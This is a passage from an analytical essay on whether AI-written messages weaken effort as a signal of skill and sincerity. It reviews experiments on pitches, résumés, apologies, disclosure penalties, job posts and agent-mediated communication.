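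Vaccari, by contrast, assumes that AI saves weaker senders more effort, which is similar to a negative covariance. The pessimistic and optimistic views therefore disagree largely about a fact researchers can measure. Cowgill's favourite example of a positive covariance is art, where a trained painter can ask an image generator for techniques that a novice has never heard of. In the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, he also suggests that experts have nearly reached the ceiling on many tests, so AI can only improve the others' results. An open-ended data analysis leaves an expert more room to improve than a one-page letter does.

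Skill at using AI may also be unrelated to skill at the job. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, give the example of surgeons with similar qualifications, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect their skill at surgery. In the numerical example above, unrelated boosts with a variance of 8 instead of 0.5 would raise the error to 0.90. Qian and Yu prove a more general result in their own model, where applicants with the same record differ in how easily they can inflate their applications. As these differences grow, the best hiring rule approaches one that uses the record alone. Employers may still require applications that hardly affect whom they hire, because the applicants do the work of writing them.

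AI readers could add more variation that has nothing to do with the job. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that AI systems prefer letters by particular models regardless of the candidate's quality. An applicant could then gain from her choice of software.

### Pitches with and without ChatGPT

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports experiments run in spring and summer 2023 with 343 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. In the hiring experiment, the writers had experience in either data science or management consulting. In the start-up experiment, they were entrepreneurs with experience in either retail or education. Everyone wrote one pitch for the field they knew and one for the field they did not, then revised both with ChatGPT. Because the same people wrote as experts and as novices, differences in general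 writing skill could not explain the results.

Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing read eight pitches each. They knew which ones ChatGPT had helped with, and they estimated the chance that each writer had experience in the field. Half the pitches came from experts, and the readers were poor at telling which. The writer was an expert in 54% of the cases where readers put the chance above 80%, and in 44% of the cases where they put it below 20%. These figures combine pitches with and without ChatGPT, but they support the claim that written pitches are a noisy signal, which means AI had little information to destroy.

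ChatGPT raised readers' ratings of the pitches by about 4 to 6% and made the ratings more alike. Readers' average estimate of the share of experts was 45% with or without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT made it harder for them to tell who the experts were, and Cowgill and colleagues estimate that screening errors rose by 4 to 9%.

The lower end of that range comes from readers' uncertainty, and the upper end from the logarithm of their squared errors. On a logarithmic scale, a rise in squared error from 0.01 to 0.09 counts as much as one from 0.09 to 0.81. The plain average of the squared errors rose by only about 1%, from 0.304 to 0.307, which is not statistically significant. With ChatGPT, readers made fewer nearly perfect estimates (19% instead of 22%), but also slightly fewer that were badly wrong (16% instead of 17%), so they mostly became more hesitant. They also said they would pay 6 to 9% more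 for more expensive evidence, such as a background check on an applicant or market research on a business idea. This came to a little over two dollars per pitch.

The average combines two groups of writers with opposite results. Among those from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped novices more than experts (an estimated covariance of −0.034), and readers' errors rose by about 18% on the logarithmic scale. Among those from countries such as France, Mexico, Poland and South Korea, it helped experts more (+0.056), and errors fell by about 16%. The researchers had expected such a difference. Someone with weak English who has worked in education for years may still know the English names of its products and methods, so she can steer ChatGPT and notice its mistakes in a way that a novice with equally weak English cannot.

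This is the best direct evidence that AI can improve a signal, but it does not fully fit the model. In the model, readers' uncertainty and their squared error measure the same loss, yet readers' uncertainty about writers from non-English-speaking countries did not clearly fall. ChatGPT also improved these writers' pitches less than other writers' pitches, although the model would predict a larger gain.

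The advantage for experts may not last either. It depended on ChatGPT needing guidance from someone who knew the field, and every assisted pitch began as the writer's own draft. The municipal engineer's agent needs neither expert guidance nor a draft, so it would find the gap in the rainfall record even for a client who had never heard of flood models. A more capable agent could therefore reduce a positive covariance to nearly zero.

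### Help with writing that people have already done

The experiment by Wiles and colleagues predates ChatGPT. In June and July 2021, the labour-market platform offered a randomly chosen half of 480,948 new jobseekers software that underlined errors in their résumés and suggested corrections, but could not write a paragraph or answer a question. The analysis covers the 194,700 people who completed a résumé and gained the platform's approval.

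Résumés in the group with the tool had about 5% fewer errors. In their first month, 3.34% of that group found work, compared with 3.09% of the others, a relative increase of 8%. Their hourly wages were also 10% higher, at about $19 instead of $17, although they had not asked for higher pay or applied for more jobs. Employers' private ratings of the people they hired averaged 8.56 out of 10 with the tool and 8.63 without it, a difference well within the range of chance. If employers had relied on good writing as a sign of ability, the tool should have lowered those ratings.

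Wiles and her co-authors explain this with what they call the clarity view, which holds that good writing makes it easier to see what a worker can do, even if writing well is no sign of ability. In a simple version of their model, half the workers are able and worth 10 to an employer, and the rest are worth nothing. Employers pay what they expect a worker to be worth. An able worker can prove her ability by writing a good résumé, but a less able worker can't write one because she has no ability to prove. Suppose a good résumé takes 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 units of effort, with a fifth of the able workers at each level. Only those who need 2 or 4 units will write one. The other able workers earn 3.75, the same as the less able, because employers can't tell the two groups apart. If a tool halves the effort, every able worker writes a good résumé and earns 10, and the less able workers earn nothing.

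In this example, judging applicants by their writing penalised able people who found writing hard, so help with writing benefits both them and their employers. This depends on the tool being unable to produce a good résumé for someone without the qualifications. A grammar checker roughly meets that condition, but an agent that can compose a plausible account of someone's strengths may not.

The ratings are also weaker evidence than they first appear. If the tool only added hires, the additional workers made up about one in fourteen of all hires in the group that had it. Their ratings could have averaged 7.6, a point below the others, and lowered the group's average only from 8.63 to 8.56. The data are equally compatible with no decline. The researchers calculate that the additional workers are unlikely to have been worse by as much as 2.4 points, but a smaller drop could have gone unnoticed.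 Cowgill raises a similar doubt in his interview, noting that failing to detect worse hires is not evidence of better ones. On the other hand, employers were paying more per hour, so one might have expected them to complain sooner.

More polished writing is not always clearer. In the Dutch experiments on cover letters, Abbas Nejad and colleagues found that ChatGPT reduced grammatical errors but made letters harder to read because it used longer words. In the job market that Wiles and colleagues studied, the writing tool did little to close the gap between native and non-native speakers. It removed more errors from the résumés of jobseekers outside the four English-speaking countries, but the chance of finding work rose by a similar proportion in both groups, 8.4% and 7.4%.

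### Sincerity and priority

An expert writes a better pitch partly because she knows what to put in it, and AI can help her express that knowledge. Wanting a meeting doesn't give the engineer similar knowledge, only a willingness to spend longer on the letter. The main model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* leaves out that willingness by assuming that every sender puts in the same effort. Fradkin objects in the interview that cover letters mostly show whether someone bothered to customise them. Cowgill replies that a letter can be a useful sign of interest to a less prestigious employer. He is right, but he thereby concedes that such a letter doesn't test skill.

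AI could still help sincere people more if they gave it more detail. Someone who regrets missing a friend's concert might tell her agent which piece the friend had practised for months, while someone who just wants the matter closed might only ask for an apology. The sincere person would get the better letter, as the expert does in the model. But the indifferent person could add the same detail in a few seconds, and an agent with access to the friends' messages could find it without being told. None of these experiments measured whether AI helps sincere people more.

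The clarity view supports helping people who feel regret but express it badly, since a friend may otherwise mistake a clumsy apology for a careless one. But an insincere person can get an equally good apology from an agent, unlike the less able worker in the résumé example. Help with wording therefore makes readers less likely to doubt a sincere sender, but it also makes them more likely to believe an insincere one.

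On priority, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, by Wiles and Horton, reports an experiment in which an online labour market offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of matches did not rise. The additional posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring, and the posts written with AI were more generic. Jobseekers wasted time on these posts. Wiles told MIT Sloan that AI breaks the link between the work an employer puts into a post and how serious the employer is. The AI-drafted posts were all of similar length, and those that had taken employers the least time attracted more applicants.

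The contrast with the résumé experiment suggests that AI is better at conveying what someone can do than how much they want something. But the comparison is imperfect, because the résumé tool corrected people's own text, while the other tool wrote complete drafts of employers' posts. Wiles notes this difference in her doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in Labor Market Matching*. A tool that only corrected employers' posts might have left more evidence of their intentions.

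An agent can still give a verifiable reason for urgency, such as the date on which the engineer's council votes on a flood wall. But it can truthfully give the same date to all sixty hydrologists, so a hydrologist who receives it learns that the engineer needs an answer soon, but not whether she particularly wants one from him.

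## The view that sincerity requires the sender's own effort

On one view, thanks, apologies, condolences and declarations of love lose their point when someone else composes them. A woman who misses a friend's concert and has an agent write the apology may be as sorry as someone who spends an evening on the letter, but on this view the friend still has reason to complain. People who hold this view may mean that the friend has lost evidence of the regret, or that finding the words is part of apologising, as turning up is part of a visit. Better evidence of regret would meet the first complaint, but it wouldn't satisfy a friend who wanted the evening's attention for its own sake.

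### Having a feeling and finding the words for it

In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle set out the conditions under which someone succeeds in thanking, promising or warning. If a woman thanks her neighbour for feeding her cat, he must have fed it, she must believe that this did her good, and her words must count as an expression of gratitude. Searle added a sincerity condition, that she feels grateful. If she doesn't, she has still thanked him, but insincerely, because anyone who says "thank you" presents herself as grateful. The same is true of apologies, except that the feeling is regret.

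The sincerity condition concerns the sender's state of mind, not the source of her words. Thanks copied from an etiquette book are sincere if the sender is grateful, and working hard on an original letter does not make an ungrateful sender sincere. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz, 2025) argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies on their own account. By the sincerity condition, however, an agent can write a sincere apology for its principal as long as she has the regret it expresses.

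Searle's condition still rules out some uses of agents. Suppose a manager tells her agent to send condolences whenever a colleague loses a relative. The agent finds a death notice on Tuesday and sends a letter at once, but the manager doesn't hear of the death until Friday. When the letter goes out, nobody feels the sorrow it expresses, though the manager would if she knew. If the agent asked her first, she could feel sorry before the letter went out, and approving it would take her a few seconds. Sincerity in Searle's sense therefore requires her to know what she is responding to, but it takes very little work.

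Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, similarly distinguish "feeling labor", the inner work of having an emotion, from "articulation labor", the work of putting it into words that a partner can take in. A friend or an AI system can draft the message but can't feel the emotion on the sender's behalf. Wang and Luppi collected 131 public posts, videos and articles from 2023 to 2026 about people who used AI to write to their romantic partners or to interpret their partners' messages. Users most often described the AI as a translator. One user knew he was sorry but couldn't find a way to say so without sounding defensive.

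Feeling and wording are not always separate, because people sometimes work out what they feel as they write. Another user could not tell whether she was angry or just hurt until she started typing to ChatGPT and it asked her a question. Writing an apology without an agent can have the same effect. Someone may begin with a vague wish to get the matter over with, try to state what she did wrong, and remember that her friend had asked her three times to come, so that the effort of writing produces some of her regret. She loses this opportunity if an agent turns her one-line instruction into a finished apology, but she might keep it if the agent first asks her what happened and why it mattered.

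This is a good reason for people to write their own apologies, but it makes effort a way to come to feel regret, not a requirement of sincerity. Someone who already knows what she did wrong could skip the drafting, and her apology would be no less sincere by Searle's standard. The experiments on AI-written messages described below also don't test whether effort has this effect, because they measure recipients' reactions and not senders' feelings.

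### Secretaries, greeting cards and speechwriters

People used words written by others long before AI. Secretaries wrote thank-you letters for their employers to sign, card companies printed verses, and speechwriters drafted tributes for politicians to read at funerals. If recipients accept these messages as sincere, sincerity can't require senders to write their own words. One commenter in Wang and Luppi's collection made this argument by comparing AI help to picking out a nice greeting card.

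The comparison holds only if the recipient knows about the help. Someone who opens a birthday card can see that the sender didn't write the verse, so she credits him for remembering the date, choosing the card and adding a line of his own. A mayor's audience knows that he has a speechwriter and listens mainly for what he is willing to stand by in public. These customs show that people can express real feelings in someone else's words, but not that a sender may let the recipient believe the words are his own.

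Wang and Luppi describe a wife who discovered that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her, and for every apology over several months. The most popular reply to her post was an objection to the lying. Another woman asked why her partner couldn't have put even a little soul into his apology, a complaint that honesty would not have resolved.

Partners' reactions when senders volunteered that they had used AI help separate the complaint about missing effort from the complaint about deception. Some partners felt reassured that the sender had tried to get the message right. One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but decided it showed he cared. But negative reactions far outnumbered positive ones, which suggests that many partners mind the missing effort even when nobody has deceived them. The proportions mean little, because Wang and Luppi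 searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", and contented couples rarely post about their messages.

### What an AI label takes away

An experiment can separate the effect of authorship from the quality of the writing by showing everyone the same text and changing only what they believe about its author. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) did this in two studies with 399 people in total. Participants imagined that they and a friend, John, belonged to a neighbourhood group. One of them had organised a fair with the other's help, and the group had harshly criticised the plan. John then sent a short message that either apologised for his bad suggestions or blamed the participant for theirs. Half of the participants saw a note under the message that AI had helped to write parts of it. ChatGPT had generated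 all the messages.

In the first study, 119 participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and how likely a cold person would be to do so. From these ratings the researchers calculated a signal-validity score, which measures how strongly a behaviour points to one trait over its opposite. They illustrate it with someone who steals from a roommate's wallet. If a participant gives an honest person a 1 for likelihood and a dishonest person a 6, then

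signal validity for honesty = 1 / (1 + 6) = 0.14

and the score for dishonesty is 6/7, or 0.86. A score of 0.5 means that the behaviour is equally likely from both kinds of person and reveals nothing. If the ratings were true probabilities, and the reader had thought John equally likely to be warm or cold beforehand, the score would be the chance that he is warm given his message.

In the second study, 280 other people rated John's warmth directly, on a scale from 1 to 7. The study added a version of the story in which the group had praised the fair, and John either thanked the participant or bragged about his own part in it.

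| Message | Signal validity for warmth: no label / AI label | John's warmth: no label / AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.75 / 0.50 | 5.83 / 4.75 |
| Thanks | not tested | 5.59 / 4.76 |
| Blame | 0.39 / 0.50 | 4.08 / 4.22 |
| Brag | not tested | 4.08 / 4.31 |

The AI label made John look colder only when he apologised or gave thanks, which suggests that readers did not take the use of AI itself as a sign of coldness. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that readers treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of character, good or bad. Without a label, John looked 1.75 points warmer when he apologised than when he blamed the participant. With a label, the gap was 0.53. The gap between thanking and bragging shrank from 1.51 to 0.45, so the label removed about 70% of the difference in both pairs.

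The evidence is much stronger for warm messages than for cold ones. The rise in the score for blame, from 0.39 to 0.50, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and so could the small rises in John's warmth when he blamed or bragged. The data don't establish that AI makes blame seem kinder, but they do make it unlikely that the label harms a sender who blames someone as much as it harms one who apologises.

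Khadpe and colleagues also asked participants who saw the label why John had used AI. Needing help to find the right words accounted for 73 of the 145 reasons they gave, and not caring enough about the other person for only 9. They also rated John less competent, at 4.09 instead of 4.70. Most participants apparently believed that he had the feeling, as users who call AI a translator would hope, but his apology still helped him less. If the woman who missed the concert sent a labelled apology, her friend probably wouldn't conclude that she was indifferent, but the friend's opinion of her might barely change. Since everyone in these studies received some message, the results don't show whether a labelled apology is better than none.

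How much readers object to AI seems to depend on the purpose of the message and how much of it remains the sender's own. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed 547 people an opinion in favour of remote work, either in an office email or in a social media post. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the email's sender 5.53 for trustworthiness when he had written it alone and 5.38 when AI had helped him refine and present his thoughts, a difference that could be due to chance. The rating fell to 4.11 when AI had written the email without his oversight. For the social media post, even help with refining lowered trust, from 5.59 to 4.80.

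AI use matters more in workplace apologies than in workplace opinions. In *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, Glikson and Asscher found that readers considered an apology less authentic, and were less willing to forgive the sender, when the sender had used AI. The effect was weaker when the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. By contrast, in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, Hedrih (2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label made little difference to how people rated a short text about nutrition. Readers of nutrition advice have no reason to care about the author's feelings. But only about 42% of those who read the labelled text recalled any mention of a source, so many of them may have missed the label.

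### Whether recipients suspect anything

Few people add such a label to an apology. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) tested what recipients assume when there is no label. In November 2024, the researchers asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, an application for a job as a nanny, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback, and ChatGPT had written all four. The researchers told one group that Alex had written every word, another that Alex had sent an AI-generated text unchanged, and a third that either was possible. They told a fourth group nothing about authorship. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, diligence and intelligence.

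On a scale where zero is the average rating, participants gave Alex 0.39 when they knew Alex had written the message and −0.94 when they knew Alex had used AI. Those who knew that either was possible gave 0.13. Those who were told nothing gave 0.43, slightly more than those who knew Alex had written it.

Zhu and Molnar use these numbers to estimate how strongly readers suspected AI. They assume that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of the impressions she would have if she knew the answer:

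impression = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94)

where p is the probability she gives to AI. An impression of 0.13 implies a p of about 19%. For readers who received no information, the same calculation gives a value just below zero, and the statistical margin allows for an average suspicion of about 6% at most.

The researchers call these impressions overly positive because 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. However, that is the share of people who used AI, not the share of messages, and most of them wrote many other messages without help. On average, participants had used AI for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days, or about 16% of them. By that rough measure, readers who had been alerted to the possibility were not obviously naive when they estimated the chance at 19%. Readers who received no information are better evidence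 of naivety, because they judged Alex as if the chance were zero.

A second experiment, seven months later, tested 654 people with new messages, including texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports the same pattern of results. This time, participants also estimated how much mental effort the sender had made and how accurately the text reflected his feelings. Lower ratings on these two questions statistically accounted for the whole penalty for using AI. That fits the view that people value the effort behind a message, although participants who already disliked the sender might also have rated him lower on both questions.

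In a summary for the University of Michigan, Molnar notes that people who used AI at least every other day were no quicker than others to suspect its use, though they penalised disclosed use slightly less. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, describes a finding that people greatly overestimate how much others rely on AI compared with themselves. Both findings can be true, because someone can believe that other people rely heavily on AI and still not think of it when a friend writes. Participants in Zhu and Molnar's first experiment guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used AI for a message, but only 34% of the people close to them. Suspicion may therefore be weakest among friends and relatives, who exchange most of the apologies and condolences that matter.

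On Freelancer.com, by contrast, Cui and colleagues found that tailored letters lost much of their influence on hiring within months of the writing tool's arrival. Employers there read dozens of proposals for each job and later saw how well the work went, so they had many chances to notice that good letters had stopped predicting good workers. Someone who gets three serious apologies a year, and seldom finds out whether the senders meant them, has little to learn from. This difference in feedback is probably one reason a signal of sincerity can stay credible longer than a signal of ability.

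Even an ambiguous sign of AI involvement can make a message seem less sincere. Two experiments by Cao and Li, published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in October 2026, tested this with 546 and 561 participants in China, mostly students. Lee (2026) describes the results in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article on AI-written apologies. Participants played a teacher who received an apology or a thank-you letter from a student, with a clear sign of AI involvement, an ambiguous one or none. They judged the message less sincere when it carried a sign of AI, and the effect was larger when the sign was clearer.

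Participants who had first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation were also more suspicious of the next message, though it carried no sign of AI. Their suspicion made the message seem less sincere and, in the experiment on gratitude, made them less willing to return the kindness. Cao and Li call this a sequential replicant effect. Because the video had drawn attention to AI, the result doesn't show that one AI-written apology is enough to make people distrust the next. It does agree with Zhu and Molnar's finding that merely mentioning AI lowered impressions of Alex from 0.43 to 0.13. Zhu and Molnar collected their data no later than mid-2025, and people have since had many more reminders of AI.

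### Who pays when some senders are honest

People can keep believing a signal after it stops being reliable. Suppose that 100 people have each missed a friend's concert, and 60 of them regret it. When they write their own messages, 50 of those 60 send a careful apology, and so do 5 of the 40 who feel no regret. A friend who receives a careful apology can be 91% confident that the regret is real, since 50 of the 55 senders feel it. If agents make careful apologies so easy that all 100 people send one, that confidence should drop to 60%, the share of people who feel regret. But if the recipients don't suspect that anything has changed, their confidence stays at 91%, and the 40 people who feel no regret benefit.

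Now suppose that 20 of the 100 admit that an agent wrote their apology, and that 12 of these 20 feel regret, the same share as among the rest. Their friends disregard the wording and correctly put the chance of regret at 60%. The other 80 are no more likely to feel regret, yet their friends still put the chance at 91%. Discounting a disclosed apology is therefore not unfair in itself, but it leaves the sender worse off than the other 80, who receive credit they don't deserve. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) suggests that concealment could bring a further advantage, since AI-written text created more closeness than human writing, but only when it was labelled as human.

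Experiments on trust at work and in education confirm that disclosing AI use reduces trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann conducted at the University of Arizona. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed using AI. Trust fell even when the person said that AI had only proofread the work, so these participants were less forgiving than those in Glikson and Asscher's study of apologies. Trust fell most when somebody else revealed the use of AI.

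Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, attribute the loss of trust to what observers expect of people at work. Someone who discloses AI use seems to depart from normal practice, and so looks less dedicated to the job and less authentic. This goes further than Khadpe and colleagues' explanation for apologies, because AI use counts against the sender as well as making the message less informative. Both explanations may be right, since a client pays a designer for work, while a friend mostly wants to know how the sender feels. Schilke and Reimann also warn that rules requiring disclosure can penalise people who comply.

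Asking people what they want does not reveal this penalty. Participants in the experiment by Sahebi and colleagues rated the importance of disclosing AI help at 5.40 out of 7, and they expected a disclosure to leave their view of a text about the same (an average of 4.17, where 4 was neutral). Yet they gave lower trust ratings to most of the versions that involved AI. An organisation that based a disclosure rule on such a survey would underestimate how much trust its staff would lose by disclosing AI help.

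Whether a sender who cares only about her reputation should disclose AI use depends on how likely she is to be found out. Suppose she would lose 20 points of trust by disclosing and 30 by being exposed. Concealment then has the lower expected loss unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds, and it will rarely be that high between strangers who exchange one message. A long relationship offers more chances of discovery. If each of a husband's 12 AI-written cards has an independent 2% chance of giving him away, the chance that at least one does is about 21.5%. If exposure would make his wife doubt all the other cards too, so that he loses 100 points instead of 30, his expected loss from concealment is 21.5 points, slightly more than the 20 he would lose by telling her at the start.

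These incentives would change if people began to suspect AI by default. Friends would then put the chance of regret at about 60% for every careful apology, whether or not the sender disclosed using AI, so senders would gain nothing by hiding it. The harm would fall on people who still write their own apologies, as it can on freelancers who write without AI. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that these people gain little by saying they wrote every word when nobody doubts it. Saying so would be worthwhile once doubt is common, but people who used AI could make the same claim. Lee suggests that shared memories and slightly clumsy phrasing will then serve as proof of sincerity, but an agent can supply both more easily than it can visit a friend's house on the sender's behalf.

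## The view that agents who read everything make effort unnecessary

Effort helped readers choose partly because they could not read everything. If sixty requests reach the hydrologist and he has time for ten, reading ten at random gives him a one-in-six chance of seeing the best one. When a tailored letter took forty minutes to write, few people wrote one without a good reason, so he could read the tailored letters and skip the others. An agent that reads all sixty can judge each request by its content, which makes this shortcut unnecessary. On this view, the hydrologist loses little when good letters become easy to write.

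### Cheaper reading

Economists use the term transaction costs for the trouble of finding a partner, negotiating terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs greatly influence how firms are organised. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could do most of this work at very low cost. A person facing thousands of options has to look at a sample and rely on rules of thumb, whereas an agent can compare them all. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to filter what reaches people online and to fall for exaggeration less often than people do.

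The hydrologist's agent could also question every sender's agent, which he would never have time to do himself. It might ask how many years of river data the engineer has and what decision depends on the hydrologist's answer. Senders would save time too. If sixty engineers each spend forty minutes on a letter and he can meet only one of them, the other fifty-nine have together spent more than thirty-nine hours for nothing.

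This works best when the reader can easily describe what he wants. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where the seller mainly cares about price and speed, with buying one, where dozens of things matter and small errors in describing them can add up. The hydrologist can tell his agent to insist on twenty years of data, but he may find it much harder to explain what makes a problem interesting to him.

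Agents don't judge content alone, either. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* cites a simulation in which applicants were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted if they had used the same language model as the evaluator. Shahidi and colleagues warn that a platform's own agent may also steer its users towards whatever benefits the platform.

### Interviewing the sender

Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, propose a system for this kind of questioning. They object to a "communication theater" in which the sender's AI expands a few points into pages of prose and the recipient's AI shrinks them back. Their system, LAAC ("LLM as a Communicator"), skips the prose. One agent interviews the sender and asks about anything unclear. Another turns the transcript into a structured record, which the sender checks. The recipient then questions a third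 agent, which should answer only from the record and say when the record contains no answer.

The researchers tested LAAC on five published computer science papers, with an expert playing the author in the interview. Human evaluators judged the records 85 to 90% accurate on abstracts and main contributions, but only 60 to 70% accurate on detailed methods and statistics. For example, a stated accuracy of 94.3% could become "high accuracy". When the researchers processed the same transcript ten times, a limitation mentioned in the interview appeared in only seven of the records.

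They also asked the answering agent fifty questions. It answered accurately 82% of the time when the record held the answer. When the record didn't, the agent made up a plausible answer 31% of the time and rarely expressed uncertainty. At that rate, if the hydrologist's agent asked each of sixty senders' agents about something their principals never mentioned, about nineteen would invent an answer.

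These are early results from a small test of one system, and newer models may well do better. A sender who checks the record could also catch a missing limitation, though not an answer invented afterwards. But accuracy solves only part of the hydrologist's problem, because even a flawless version of LAAC would only relay what the engineer had told it, including her claim that his advice matters to her more than anyone else's.

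### Asking how much someone cares

The hydrologist's agent can ask how much the engineer wants the meeting, but the hydrologist learns as little from a stranger's answer as from the label "urgent". If the agent asks follow-up questions, the engineer just expresses more enthusiasm.

Suppose he can help with twelve of the sixty requests, and a quarter of all senders care a great deal about getting his advice. If how much they care is unrelated to whether he can help, three of those twelve senders care a great deal. His agent can find him a problem he can help with, but his chance of picking a keen sender is still one in four, as it was before the agent read the requests. In the earlier example of interest, by contrast, only keen people wrote.

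In practice, the two are often related. An engineer who cares about her river may have spent a year measuring it herself, and an agent that reads closely could notice this when a hurried person would not. The agent would then be relying on effort she had put into the problem instead of the letter. This helps the agent judge her long-standing interests, but much less whether she particularly wants to see him.

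Faster reading also doesn't give the hydrologist more free time. His agent can read six thousand messages as easily as sixty, but he still has one free half hour on Thursday, and someone has to decide who gets it. Shahidi and colleagues warn that customised applications that take little effort to write may flood employers and make it harder to pick the right candidate. They expect platforms to bring back costly signals, for instance by charging for posts. So even these economists, who make a strong case for agents as readers, do not expect content to replace every other signal.

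### Truthful rankings

An agent that could not lie about its principal's priorities might solve this problem. The hydrologist could ask the engineer's agent where he ranked among the people it had contacted, and favour senders who put him first. He would learn a good deal about priority, but not how much each sender wanted to meet him. Someone who ranked him first might barely want a meeting, while a student who ranked him third would travel across the country for one.

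But the engineer may not want such an agent. Suppose a meeting with a famous modeller is worth 10 to her and one with the hydrologist is worth 8. Each man considers only people who rank him first. The modeller accepts one in five of them, and the hydrologist four in five. If her agent truthfully ranks the modeller first, she can expect 0.2 × 10 = 2. If it falsely ranks the hydrologist first, she can expect 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. Other senders have the same incentive to lie, and once enough of them do, the hydrologist learns little from being ranked first.

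Deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, removes the temptation. Everyone submits a ranking to a central clearing house, which first sends each request to the sender's top choice. Each recipient provisionally keeps the requests he likes best, as many as he has room for, and rejects the rest. Each rejected request goes to the next name on the sender's list and competes there on equal terms with those that arrived earlier. This continues until no more requests can move. The engineer can safely list the modeller first because that doesn't hurt her chances with the hydrologist.

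Shahidi and colleagues note that few markets use the procedure because people find it tiring to rank every option. Agents could work out people's rankings from their conversations and past choices. But the procedure keeps senders honest only if recipients don't favour those who rank them highly, and the hydrologist wanted to favour them. The procedure would match him with a sender who couldn't have got a meeting she preferred to his, but he still wouldn't know how much she cared about meeting him. Ordinary email also has no clearing house to run the procedure.

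Rankings could also become honest even if not every sender wants them to be. If agents must be truthful but may decline to answer, senders who rank the hydrologist first will say so. Silence then implies second place or lower, so those who rank him second are better off saying so too, and the same reasoning puts pressure on senders further down the list to disclose. But the hydrologist would have to know that the agents can't lie, and that the engineer hasn't told her agent that all sixty hydrologists are her first choice.

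People also have good reasons to keep their preferences private. A buyer whose agent reveals that she loves a house will probably pay more for it, and Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold such information. Questions can also reveal private information, as when a jobseeker asks about maternity leave. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that both sides could agree in advance to let their agents ask every legally permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers. Honest people benefit from this deliberate pooling, because a question about maternity leave reveals nothing about any one applicant if every applicant's agent asks it.

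### More job posts, no more hires

Wiles and Horton's experiment with AI-drafted job posts shows how easier writing can affect volume and intent. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an early draft of the study, covers the 181,962 newly registered employers who took part in June and July 2023. Employers who accepted an AI draft first described the job in a sentence or two. One wanted an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in certain business media, and the AI's draft called for strong knowledge of Excel, research skills and attention to detail. Three-quarters of employers accepted the offer of a draft, and most of them left it unedited, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*.

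| Measure | No AI draft offered | AI draft offered |
|---|---|---|
| New employers who posted a job | 24.8% | 30.4% |
| Average time spent writing a post | 8.1 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Median length of a post | 56 words | 88 words |
| Total applications | 369,020 | 475,585 |
| Posts that led to a hire | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| New employers who hired someone | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The number of applications for each hire therefore rose from about 85 to about 110. Employers with access to the tool also seemed less serious once applications arrived, since they started about 16% fewer conversations with applicants per post. In the later version of the study, Wiles and Horton estimate that the loss to jobseekers and the market from each post was six times what the employer saved in writing time.

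The fall in hires per post has two possible causes. The additional posts may have led to no hires while the others did as well as before, which would have lowered the hiring rate from 19.2% to about 15.7%, matching the observed drop. Or some of the additional posts may have led to hires while vaguer descriptions reduced hiring from the rest. The totals are consistent with both explanations, and Wiles and Horton think both played a part.

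An interviewing agent like LAAC's could probably fix the vagueness by asking the employer which media he meant and how large the database should be. It would help less with employers who only wanted to see who was available, because they could answer those questions as well as employers who intended to hire. A jobseeker's agent couldn't have checked their hiring records either, because all the employers in the experiment were new to the platform.

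If agents also wrote the applications, however, unserious posts would waste much less of jobseekers' time. A 2023 experiment could not measure this advantage of delegating on both sides, because people still wrote to employers themselves. The likely drawback is even more applications per post. Some people may also stop applying, so even an agent that reads every application would miss them. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, in which participation was about a quarter lower when they learned that AI would do the matching.

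### What reading and replying used to show

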